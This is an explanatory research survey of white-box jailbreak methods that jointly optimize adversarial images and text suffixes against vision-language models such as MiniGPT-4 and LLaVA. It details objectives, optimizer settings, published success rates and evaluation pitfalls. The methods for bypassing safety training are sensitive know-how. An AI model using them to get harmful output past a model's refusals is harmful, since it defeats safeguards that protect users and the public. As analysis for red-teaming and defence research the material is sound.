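# Jointly optimizing adversarial images and text prompts against vision-language models

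## How images and text can both be optimized against a model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but a program can also search for them by changing the input slightly, measuring whether a compliant reply has become more probable, and repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. A single-input attack runs this search on only the image or only the text. Joint optimization searches over both, and the search for each takes the other into account.

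Research papers also call vision-language models VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs. The usual targets are small open models released between 2023 and 2025, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and the success rates below are for those models.

### How an image enters a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. All further processing works on this sequence of vectors. To add vision, developers usually produce more vectors of the same kind from the image and put them in the same sequence. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, write this down for models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4:

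$$H^{i} = W \cdot I(x), \qquad H^{t} = T(t), \qquad Y = f([H^{i}, H^{t}])$$

Here $x$ is the image and $I$ is an image encoder, often a ready-made network such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The projection layer $W$ maps the encoder's output into the text embedding space. $T$ turns the text $t$ into embeddings, and the language model $f$ produces the reply $Y$ from the combined sequence. In MiniGPT-4, a 224 by 224 pixel image takes up 32 positions in that sequence, as many as a short paragraph of text.

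Other designs combine images and text differently. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a general scheme of encoders, a fusion step and a decoder. Fusion ranges from simple concatenation to attention layers that let one kind of input guide how the other is processed. A gradient attack relies on every stage from input to output being differentiable.

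Training uses gradients to find how to change each weight, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to find how to change each part of the input. The image and text vectors enter the same computation, which produces the output probabilities, so one backward pass from the output gives a gradient for every pixel and every token position. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses these gradients to build a single image and suffix for many requests. It compares this joint optimization to an ordinary image attack that updates different pixels of one picture at the same time. The comparison holds for computing the gradients, but using them is much harder for tokens than for pixels.

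### The objective

Most of these attacks minimize a loss of the following form:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, s) = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} \log p(y_i \mid q_i, s, x)$$

The $q_i$ are harmful requests, $x$ is the image, and $s$ is a suffix, a short string of optimized tokens added after the request. Each $y_i$ is an affirmative target, the compliant opening of a reply, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The probability of a target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Lowering the loss makes the compliant opening more probable, averaged over all $Q$ requests.

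This target comes from text attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, any one of which may be improbable, and because an answer written for one request can't be reused for another. An affirmative opening avoids both problems, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The target also restates the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", a suffix could lower the loss by changing the subject to something harmless.

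Averaging the objective over several requests favors a suffix or image that works across requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests, and it succeeded on 100 unseen requests 98% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two text-only models from 2023. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) used the same objective but optimized only the image, and found that 25 training requests were enough for an image to generalize to 300 new ones. A universal pair applies the same averaging to one image and one piece of text together.

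### Pixels move, tokens jump

For the image, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In a common form, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the allowed range. If the attacker can submit any picture, $\Pi$ only has to keep pixel values valid. If the image must resemble a given photograph, $\Pi$ also keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For instance, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ lets each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

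Text can't be changed in such small steps, because tokens are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest substitutions. For each position in the suffix, GCG makes a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if the current token were replaced with each other token in the vocabulary, and it lists the $k$ most promising substitutes. It then draws a random batch of candidate suffixes, each differing from the current one by a single token, and runs them all through the model to measure their true loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

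The forward tests are necessary because the gradient describes the loss only near the current token, and a swap moves far from it. These tests also take up nearly all the computation. In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and $k$ was 256, which gives 5,120 possible swaps at each step. GCG tested 512 of them (the search width) at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 forward tests per training request.

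The success of a text attack depends heavily on how it searches for token swaps. AutoPrompt, an older method, chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt's universal suffix succeeded on 35% of unseen requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 84% for GCG's. A weak result from one text optimizer may therefore not mean that text attacks in general are weak.

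Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, put PGD and GCG in one loop for models that take audio in place of images, and their algorithm is the clearest statement of how the two fit together. PGD first moves the continuous input from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$. GCG then picks the next suffix from its candidate set $C$ with the updated input already in place:

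$$s_{k+1} = \arg\min_{s' \in C} \mathcal{L}(x_{k+1}, s')$$

Each candidate suffix is therefore judged by how well it works with the current signal, and the next change to the signal starts from the best suffix.

### The universal adversarial image

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known image-only attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues later named it the Visual Adversarial Jailbreak Method (VAJM), and other papers adopted the name. Its objective differs from the one above. Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences and ran 5,000 steps of PGD to find an image that makes the model likely to produce those sentences when the image is its only input. They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions that they had not used in the search.

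The effect extended well beyond the sentences in the corpus. On the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, an adversarial image whose pixels could be changed without limit raised the success rate for instructions about violence and crime from 50.1% to 84.0%, and for disinformation from 48.9% to 91.1%. Transfer, meaning success on a model the attacker did not optimize against, was weaker. With an ordinary image, LLaVA gave toxic continuations to 9.2% of provocative prompts. An image optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised this to 17.9%, and one optimized on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%.

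Qi and colleagues also ran one of the earliest matched comparisons of image and text attacks. Their text attack replaced the 32 image vectors with 32 optimized tokens and used the same loss, corpus, batch size and number of steps. It took about 12 times the computation but ended with a higher loss than the image attack, even when the image had to stay within 16/255 of a photograph of a panda. Its success rates on harmful instructions were mostly lower too, and for violence and crime it reached only 24.0%, less than half the rate with an ordinary image and no attack.

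Images may be easier to optimize than text partly because their search space is larger. By Qi and colleagues' count, a small image has about $10^{362507}$ possible values, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 have $10^{128}$. Continuity is probably the larger advantage, since size alone would not make a search easy. PGD can improve thousands of pixels a little at every step, while a token search changes one word at a time and has to check each change. Qi and colleagues warned that better text optimizers might narrow the gap. Their text attack used AutoPrompt, which GCG overtook within weeks.

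### Co-Attack and its successors

Researchers attacked images and text together before chat models with vision were common. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, which score how well a picture and a text match. These models have no safety training to defeat, so an attack succeeds if, for example, the model retrieves the wrong caption or misclassifies whether a sentence follows from a picture. The attacks could change only one word of the text and could shift each pixel value by at most 2/255.

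Changing both inputs generally reduced the model's performance more than changing one. But Zhang and colleagues noticed that two changes made separately can counteract each other, which they call a "1+1<1" effect. In their example, changing only the image flips ALBEF's prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction", and adding an independently chosen change to the text flips it back. Both changes shift the model's internal representation, and if the shifts point in different directions, they partly cancel.

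Their remedy, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because the discrete search is harder to steer. It then optimizes the image with the changed text in place, using a loss term that rewards the combined shift. On the Flickr30K photo collection, against CLIP with a transformer image encoder, the attack success rate, measured by whether the right caption ranked first, was 56.2% when only the image was changed, 64.0% when the image and text were changed separately, and 73.8% with Co-Attack.

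The other results are less uniform. On the task of checking whether a sentence follows from a picture, a strong image-only attack on ALBEF reached 77.3%. Adding a separately made text change lowered this to 70.6%, while Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, reached 79.3%. In one caption-retrieval test with ALBEF, on the MSCOCO collection, the uncoordinated pair beat Co-Attack, 60.5% to 58.8%. Coordination often helps, but how much depends on the model and the task.

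*VLATTACK* (2023) continued this line with a search that alternates between image and text changes, tested on five models and six tasks. More recently, *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, AAAI 2026) optimizes both inputs at once to cause wrong answers in captioning and question answering. Its text change is a small continuous shift of the prompt's embedding, which avoids the difficulty of optimizing discrete tokens, but a user who can only type words can't directly enter such a shift. GCG and related methods search over discrete tokens instead, which is slower but produces text that anyone can paste into a prompt.

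### Four ways to combine the inputs

Attacks that change both inputs differ in how much the search for one depends on the other.

| Way of combining | How the attacker makes the pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent combination | Optimizes each input without the other, then submits them together | Baseline tested by Wang, Hu and colleagues |
| Sequential optimization | Finishes one input, then optimizes the other with the finished one in place | Co-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues |
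| Alternating optimization | Works on each input in turn over several rounds | Main attack of Wang, Hu and colleagues |
| Simultaneous optimization | Updates both inputs within one loop | Wang, Ji and colleagues; Krishnan and colleagues |

Optimizing the image and text independently and then combining them is the easiest approach to set up, since the attacker can use an existing method for each. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, did this with a GCG suffix and an image made by Qi and colleagues' method. They optimized both on one of two small surrogate models (open models that stand in for the real target), MiniGPT-v2-7B or LLaVA-7B, and then tested them on other models. The combination transferred better than either half alone in several settings, though still poorly, and it worked least well on larger models. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to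 the lack of interaction between the two searches. Their own method alternates between the two, running a number of image steps, then a number of suffix steps, and then repeating both.

A sequential attack adapts the second input to the first, but not the reverse. Co-Attack, for example, changes the text first and then adapts the image to it. This restriction matters if the best suffix for a blank image works poorly with an optimized one. Optimizing in sequence also saves computation, because the search for the first input can ignore the second.

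Some pairs fall outside the table because the attacker optimizes only one half. Shayegani and colleagues pair an optimized image with a vague, harmless-looking question about an unnamed object, which the image supplies. To make the image, the attacker takes the encoder's vector for a forbidden subject and changes a harmless-looking picture until its vector is close to that one. This search doesn't use the language model, so the attacker needs access only to the image encoder, which is often public. The optimization took 10 to 15 minutes on a single modest GPU. They tested the images on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 and found that imitating the vector of a harmful picture, or of a picture of harmful words, worked much better than imitating the vector of the words as text.

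In such a pair, neither the image nor the question would do much alone, since the question doesn't specify a request without the image. The two depend on each other completely even though nobody optimized them jointly, so this dependence is poor evidence that a joint search is useful.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that a joint attack on the image and text succeeds on 90% of requests, an image attack on 70% and a text attack on 40%. The joint attack's advantage could come from better coordination between the inputs, a better objective, more computation or the mere presence of a second adversarial input. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

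A fair comparison of joint and single-input attacks gives them the same objective and the same amount of computation. VAJM optimizes an image for derogatory sentences, while GCG optimizes text for affirmative openings, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the input. Wang, Ji and colleagues therefore added an image-only attack that uses GCG's target. Computation is harder to equalize. A joint run of 1,000 steps updates both inputs 1,000 times, while a single-input run of the same length updates only one. Studies usually give every attack the same number of steps, which favours the joint attack. A stricter test would let the single-input attacks use the leftover computation for extra steps, restarts or a wider search. Search width should also be checked separately. Krishnan and colleagues tested 32 candidate suffixes per step where Zou and colleagues tested 512, so the text-only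 scores from Krishnan and colleagues probably understate what text alone can do.

When an attack changes only the image or only the text, researchers must also decide what to supply for the other input. MiniGPT-4 uses the language model Vicuna unchanged, so without an image it is identical to Vicuna. It may behave differently when given an ordinary photograph, so a text attack may have different results with and without one.

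Comparing a joint attack with an image and a text prompt that were optimized separately and then combined isolates the effect of joint optimization. In the invented example, if the separately optimized pair also reaches 90%, the second input explains the gain and joint optimization added nothing. If the pair reaches 75%, joint optimization added 15 percentage points. An experiment that compares the joint attack only with single-input attacks cannot distinguish these cases. A sequential arm, in which one input is optimized first and the second is then optimized to work with it, shows whether both inputs must adapt to each other or whether one-way adaptation is enough.

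The success rate of the best text-only attack is also easy to confuse with the success rate of a pair's text when its image is removed. In the invented example, the best text-only attack succeeds 40% of the time. The pair's text might succeed only 5% of the time without the image, because the search never tested that suffix alone and had no reason to make it work alone. The 5% reflects how the pair relies on its two parts and doesn't show that text attacks are weak. Likewise, the gap between the pair's 90% and this 5% doesn't measure the pair's advantage over a suffix optimized to work alone. The same distinction applies to the image.

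Krishnan and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For their main comparison, they optimized audio-only and text-only attacks from scratch, with all other settings fixed. In a separate analysis, they removed one half of each finished audio-text pair and examined where the model's internal representations moved.

### Who counts the successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the reply as a successful jailbreak. The judge can be a list of words, a person or another model, and the choice of judge can change the ASR considerably.

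The keyword judge, the simplest kind, searches the reply for phrases typical of refusals and records a success if it finds none. The appendix of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints a typical list, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and the single word "illegal". This method wrongly counts nonsense as a success because it contains no apology, and wrongly counts a fully compliant answer as a failure if it mentions in passing that something is illegal.

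The first kind of error is more serious for the attacks described here, because they optimize for an affirmative opening, which is very nearly what the keyword judge rewards. Wang, Ji and colleagues show a reply to a request for a message encouraging self-harm. The reply begins in the requested voice and then turns into advice to seek help, so a keyword judge could easily count it as a success. They considered such judges too lenient and read the replies themselves, counting only harmful output that was relevant and useful.

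Human judges can recognize an evasive or useless answer, but they are slow and their standards differ. Zou and colleagues accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which is a looser standard than requiring useful output. The labour involved also keeps test sets small. Qi and colleagues judged ten sampled replies to each of 40 instructions by hand.

Model judges scale better. Wang, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each attack had succeeded, and Krishnan and colleagues used both keyword matching and Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content. Their two judges showed the same trends, which makes the ranking of the attacks more believable even if the exact percentages remain uncertain. Some papers also use toxicity classifiers, which measure how offensive a text is rather than whether the model complied with a request. They can therefore miss politely worded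 instructions for a crime and flag insults that don't answer any request.

The way replies are counted affects the ASR as much as the choice of judge does. Qi and colleagues averaged over their ten replies. Zou and colleagues, testing Google's PaLM-2, sampled eight replies and recorded a success if any one of them complied, which gives higher figures for the same behaviour. An ASR is also hard to interpret without the compliance rate for unattacked requests. MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of Qi and colleagues' instructions about violence and crime when the accompanying picture was harmless, so an ASR of 50% on those instructions would show no improvement over the baseline.

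## The Universal Master Key: one image and one suffix for any request

The Universal Master Key (UMK) is a noise-like image paired with a 20-token suffix. An attacker submits the image, types any harmful request and adds the suffix. Wang, Ji and colleagues presented the method in 2024 and tested it on the version of MiniGPT-4 that uses the language model Vicuna-13B.

UMK combines two attacks that each optimize a single input. Wang and colleagues first optimize the image with VAJM's objective, which makes the model more likely to produce a set of derogatory sentences. They then optimize the image and suffix together with GCG's objective, which makes the model more likely to begin its response with an affirmative phrase.

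### An image first, then the pair

In the first stage, the image starts as random noise and the text input is empty. PGD changes the pixels for 5,000 steps to approximate

$$x_1 = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{j=1}^{66} -\log p(c_j \mid x, \varnothing)$$

The $c_j$ are the 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues collected for VAJM. Of these, 21 attack a gender, 28 a race and 17 humanity as a whole. The search uses no requests at this stage and produces an ordinary VAJM image.

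The second stage starts from $x_1$, adds a suffix $s$ and minimizes the affirmative-target loss $\mathcal{L}(x, s)$ over both inputs. It uses 66 requests sampled at random from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions with affirmative targets. The stage runs for 2,000 steps on batches of eight requests. PGD updates the image at every step, and GCG also updates the suffix at every tenth step, with a search width of 250.

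The derogatory sentences influence the final image and suffix only through the starting image, because the second loss does not include them. Later steps can weaken that influence.

Wang and colleagues used both objectives because they had seen each one fail by itself. A VAJM image makes the model's language hostile but also makes the model worse at following instructions. In one of their examples, the model responded to a request for malicious software with a tirade about human beings and wrote no software. With an image optimized for affirmative targets, the model agrees to the request but then gives harmless advice. Wang and colleagues hoped that an image that already inclined the model toward harmful text would keep the rest of the reply harmful once the model had agreed. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *JPS*, later argued that forcing a fixed affirmative opening can distract the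 model from the request as a whole, so that the reply drifts off the subject.

### Results on held-out requests

For the main test, Wang and colleagues drew 100 AdvBench requests that they had not used for optimization and judged the replies by hand. GCG-V is their name for the image-only attack with affirmative targets.

| Attack on MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) | What it optimizes | Objective | ASR, 66 training requests | ASR, 100 held-out requests |
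|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | None | Not reported | 37% |
| GCG | Suffix | Affirmative targets | 68.2% | 50% |
| VAJM | Image | Derogatory sentences | Not reported | 64% |
| GCG-V | Image | Affirmative targets | 89.4% | 83% |
| UMK | Image and suffix | Both, in sequence | 100% | 96% |

UMK beat GCG-V, the best image-only attack in this test, by 13 percentage points and GCG, the text-only attack, by 46. MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with 37 of the 100 requests without any attack. GCG raised that rate by 13 points, GCG-V by 46 and UMK by 59.

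The text-only result is surprisingly low, 48 points below the 98% that Zou and colleagues reported on unseen requests for a GCG suffix against Vicuna-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one inside MiniGPT-4. Their judging was more lenient, and the experiments differed in other ways, including the prompt format, but the size of the gap suggests that a better-tuned suffix might have done much better. Wang and colleagues do not report how many steps their GCG run took or which image, if any, accompanied the suffix. The comparison with GCG-V is more informative because GCG-V is a strong image attack with the same kind of target as UMK.

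VAJM was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on insults, while the other three attacks trained on AdvBench requests and were then tested on other AdvBench requests. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues had written for VAJM. They sampled five replies to each instruction and averaged the results by category.

| Attack | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | X-risk | All 200 replies (calculated) |
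|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.8% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 33.3% | 46.0% |
| GCG | 49.2% | 48.9% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| VAJM | 81.5% | 82.2% | 85.3% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GCG-V | 66.2% | 64.4% | 84.0% | 6.7% | 68.0% |
| UMK | 87.7% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 46.7% | 90.5% |

The last column is inferred from the published percentages, which fit categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions and would make 200 replies in all. UMK still leads overall, but VAJM and GCG-V have swapped ranks. The better image objective evidently depends on the test requests. UMK did well on both sets, which gives some support for using both objectives.

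The exception is "X-risk", the category for hostility toward humanity as a whole, where VAJM beat UMK by 60.0% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues note that most X-risk instructions are questions, while the requests used for optimization are commands. VAJM may also have had an advantage because 17 of its 66 training sentences attack humanity. But if the category contains only three instructions, each attack produced 15 replies and VAJM's lead is nine successes to seven, which is too little evidence to rank the two attacks. GCG-V's result is more striking because it succeeded only once, while the unattacked model had five successes. Optimizing an image for affirmative targets may make a model less compliant with requests unlike those in the training set.

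### The second input and the second objective

UMK differs from GCG-V in two ways, since it adds a suffix and also adds the first-stage objective. To separate these changes, Wang and colleagues tested two intermediate attacks on the same 100 AdvBench requests. With GCG-V and UMK, they make a complete two-by-two comparison:

| | Image only | Image and suffix | Gain from the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
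| Affirmative targets only | 83% | 92% | 9 points |
| Derogatory sentences, then affirmative targets | 89% | 96% | 7 points |
| Gain from the second objective | 6 points | 4 points | |

Wang and colleagues report the image-only result with both objectives as 88% in their text but 89% in their table. The table is probably right, because the text also calls this result a 6-point gain over GCG-V's 83%.

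The suffix helped with either objective, and by slightly more than the first stage did. Results on the training requests were similar, with the suffix raising the ASR from 89.4% to 95.5% with one objective and from 92.4% to 100% with two. The gain from the second objective is harder to interpret because the first stage gives the image 5,000 extra steps as well as a different loss, and the extra steps may account for some of the benefit.

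With only 100 test requests, the size of these gains is uncertain. Another random sample of requests would have produced somewhat different rates, and the standard error measures how much such rates typically vary. For the gap between UMK at 96% and the image-only attack at 89%, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.037$$

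The gap of 0.07 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the suffix's benefit runs from slightly below zero to about 14 points. The gap between 83% and 92% is also about 1.9 standard errors.

This formula assumes that each attack was tested on its own random sample of requests, but both were tested on the same 100. The correct calculation depends on how many requests both attacks failed on. UMK failed on 4 and the image-only attack on 11. The gap would be about 2.7 standard errors if UMK's 4 failures were all among the other attack's 11, and about 1.8 if the two attacks failed on entirely different requests. Wang and colleagues do not publish the overlap, so 1.9 is only an approximation.

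Averaged over the two comparisons, the suffix added 8 points and the second objective added 5. If the four results are treated as independent, these gains are about 2.7 and 1.7 standard errors, respectively. The evidence is therefore reasonably good that the suffix helps, but weaker for the second objective.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test requests. Starting from different random noise could also produce a better or worse image, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out more broadly in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a significance test cannot fix a comparison whose success criterion or judge is unsound. Here the two attacks differ by seven replies, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the human judges knew which attack produced each reply.

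The ablation also does not show whether the image and suffix had to be optimized together, or how much of the gain came from letting each adapt to the other. Wang and colleagues did not test optimizing the two separately and then combining them, or optimizing one after the other. Their results do support adding a second optimized input.

### What each half contributes

To measure the suffix's contribution during optimization, Wang and colleagues recorded the loss on each batch of requests immediately before and after the suffix update. The update clearly lowered the loss, even late in the run. This is limited evidence that the suffix helps, because GCG chooses the best of 250 candidates by measuring the loss on that same batch, so a drop is to be expected. The persistent drop does indicate that the suffix search was still finding useful swaps, but it doesn't show whether a few more image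 steps would have lowered the loss just as much, or whether the swaps helped with unseen requests.

They also tested the finished image without its suffix, using the 1,225 most challenging entries in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, found at least one of six kinds of toxicity in 77.0% of the continuations with the UMK image, compared with 72.0% with the GCG-V image, 67.2% with the VAJM image and 34.3% with no attack. A second classifier, Detoxify, also found the highest rate with the UMK image, at 68.7%, but ranked VAJM above GCG-V.

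The image evidently remains effective without the suffix, at least for producing offensive language. Wang and colleagues suggest that the joint search may have produced a better image than an image-only search would. That is possible, but the UMK image was also optimized for both objectives, and this test did not include an image optimized for both without a suffix.

UMK did not lead in every kind of toxicity. Perspective API flagged identity attacks in 18.1% of continuations produced with the VAJM image, compared with 7.3% for UMK and 6.4% for GCG-V. UMK's overall lead came largely from profanity, which appeared in 62.8% of its continuations and 43.4% of VAJM's. By these measures, the UMK image resembles the GCG-V image more than the VAJM image it started from. The second stage seems to have removed much of the identity-based hostility that the first stage introduced, while making the output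 coarser overall.

None of this measures compliance with harmful requests, since the model only had to continue a text. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the UMK image alone or the suffix alone makes the model comply, so how much each contributes to compliance is unknown.

### Two images instead of an image and a suffix

A second input might help simply because it gives the attacker more to optimize. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image and optimized both images together, using the same two objectives as UMK. Each image takes up 32 token positions, so the attack controlled 64 positions, compared with 52 for an image and a 20-token suffix. Images are also easier to optimize than text, so one might expect the two-image attack to work better.

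Two images did worse than UMK in every category of the 40-instruction test, reaching 78.5% for identity attacks, 68.9% for disinformation, 85.3% for violence and crime, and 6.7% for X-risk. Given the inferred category sizes, that is 147 successes in 200 replies, compared with 181 for UMK. More adversarial positions alone therefore don't explain UMK's results, and something about the text matters.

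Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the second stage optimizes both images for agreement, so they end up carrying the same message and together overwhelm the actual request. In support, they observed that the model often gave its affirmative opening twice, or gave it once and then stopped.

These replies make the explanation plausible, but it is incomplete. UMK's suffix also targets agreement, yet it does not seem to overwhelm the request in the same way, so the effect must also depend on some other difference between images and text. The problem also occurs with a single image. GCG-V uses one image with the same affirmative targets, and it had the same 6.7% success rate for X-risk and nearly the same rate for violence and crime. Optimizing images for agreement therefore appears to cause at least part of the problem.

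The other explanation is that developers usually train vision-language models on single images paired with text, so a model may badly handle an unfamiliar input of two images and a request. If this effect were large, two images should do worse than one, but they did at least as well as GCG-V's single image in every category. That comparison doesn't isolate the number of images, though, because the two images also had the first-stage objective. VAJM, with one image and only that objective, matched or beat the two images in all four categories.

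The most useful comparison would be with one image optimized for both objectives. Wang and colleagues made such an image for their ablation, where it scored 89% on AdvBench, but they do not report its results on these 40 instructions. If it scored much higher than the two images, that would mean the second image lowers the score, while a similar score would mean only that the second image doesn't help. Pairing the adversarial image with an ordinary photograph would then show whether an extra image causes problems even without being optimized.

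Position may also matter. The adversarial image comes before the request and the suffix comes after it, so the suffix might help because it is the last thing the model processes before answering, rather than because it is text. Moving the optimized text in front of the request would test this.

### Later tests and transfer

Other researchers have since run UMK on the same version of MiniGPT-4, with conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that UMK outscored VAJM on two sets of harmful requests, by 86.7% to 73.9% on MM-SafetyBench and by 85.0% to 60.0% on HarmBench. UMK still led when they counted only replies that served the requester's purpose.

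*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reported the reverse order, with a success rate of 37.1% for UMK and 47.9% for an image-only attack of the VAJM type. Its model judge counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, answered the request and gave a fair amount of detail. This strictness helps explain why both rates are so low, but probably not why the order changed, since UMK also did better under the stricter of Chen and colleagues' two measures. The order may have changed because many of the requests were questions, the form that Wang and colleagues blamed for UMK's weak X-risk result. Niu and colleagues' image-only attack, which uses affirmative targets, reached just 15.4% in the same test, so UMK's advantage over that kind of attack has held up better than its advantage over VAJM.

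All these results come from attacks on a model whose weights the attacker can use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMK transfers poorly to other models, which they attribute to differences in architecture, parameters and tokenizers (the components that divide text into tokens). The suffix is close to gibberish, and its effect on MiniGPT-4 may not carry over to a model that divides or interprets it differently.

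Wang and colleagues give no transfer figures, but Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer on newer models in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimized a UMK pair on Qwen2-VL-7B, where it succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests. On five other open models, the same pair averaged 20.0%, about half the 40.6% those models reached with no attack. On LLaVA-1.6, it reduced compliance from 80.3% to 20.6%. A VAJM image optimized on Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 41.5%, almost the same as with no attack. Since VAJM has no suffix, differences between tokenizers cannot be the only obstacle to transfer. But UMK's much lower rate is consistent with Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the suffix means little to other models, and the suffix may even interfere with the request.

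## Alternating updates and transfer to other models

A universal pair is more useful to an attacker if it also works on models whose weights are secret, and UMK mostly does not. Wang, Hu and colleagues, a separate group from UMK's, designed the attack in *Align is not Enough* to transfer to other models. Their search alternates between updating the image and the suffix, and it averages gradients over nearby inputs to keep the pair from fitting one model too closely.

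### One input at a time

The attack minimizes the affirmative-target loss on 25 requests sampled at random from AdvBench. Each round starts with a random batch of these requests. PGD changes the image for 50 steps while the suffix stays fixed, and GCG then changes the suffix for 20 steps while the new image stays fixed. If $x_n$ and $s_n$ are the image and suffix after round $n$, the next round approximates

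$$x_{n+1} \approx \arg\min_{x} \mathcal{L}(x, s_n), \qquad s_{n+1} \approx \arg\min_{s} \mathcal{L}(x_{n+1}, s)$$

Neither search runs long enough to find a true minimum, and the attack repeats the round 50 times. The image can take any valid pixel values. The suffix has 10 tokens, while the GCG suffixes in the same experiments have 20.

With only one round, this would be a sequential attack. Repeating the round adjusts each input to changes in the other. UMK makes these adjustments more often, because it updates the suffix at every tenth image step. Long turns can also leave the search at a pair that would improve only if both the image and the suffix changed. Wang and colleagues do not report a run with a single round or a single loop, so it is unclear how much the alternating schedule matters.

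### Averaging gradients over nearby inputs

An image can reach a low loss by exploiting peculiarities of one model's weights. The loss is then low only in a small region around the image, and a slightly different model, with a slightly shifted loss surface, leaves the image outside that region. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports such regions around images optimized on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The loss was close to zero at the finished image, but shifting pixel values by 0.03 in a damaging direction, or changing the model's weights by 0.0002, was enough to break the attack.

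Averaging gradients is meant to steer the search toward wider basins. The technique comes from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, who developed it for image classifiers. At each step, the program adds small random noise $r_j$ to the image $K$ times and compares the average gradient of the noisy copies with the gradient at the image itself:

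$$v_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_k + r_j, s) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_k, s)$$

At the next step, it adds this correction to the new gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_{k+1} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_{k+1}, s) + v_k$$

If the gradient has changed little between the two steps, the new gradient and the subtracted term in $v_k$ nearly cancel, leaving roughly the average gradient of the noisy copies. A narrow pit has little influence on this average because most of the copies lie outside it, while a wide basin affects nearly all of them. The program then adds the result to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, which also smooths the path, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total.

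Wang and He tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Images optimized on the classifier Inception-v3 fooled that model every time, with or without the correction. The correction raised their success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4 and from 35.7% to 60.2% on a 101-layer ResNet.

The benefit was much smaller for the image-suffix pair. When Wang and colleagues optimized a pair on LLaVA-7B, GPT-4 judged it successful on 55% of requests with MiniGPT-v2 and 64% with MiniGPT-4. Without averaging for the image, these rates fell to 50% and 58%. Without averaging for the suffix, they fell to 52% and 60%. On LLaVA-7B itself, neither change lowered the rate by more than one point. A technique that reduces overfitting would be expected to produce this pattern, but another sample of 100 requests could also produce differences of three to six points. No run omitted both kinds of averaging,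 so their combined effect is unknown.

Averaging is less natural for text than for images. The program represents each token as a vector of zeros with a single 1, then adds noise between −1 and 1. The noisy vectors don't correspond to actual tokens, and they are hardly close to the original vector, since the noise can be as large as the 1. GCG still tests its candidate suffixes with real tokens, so the averaging affects only which swaps it tries.

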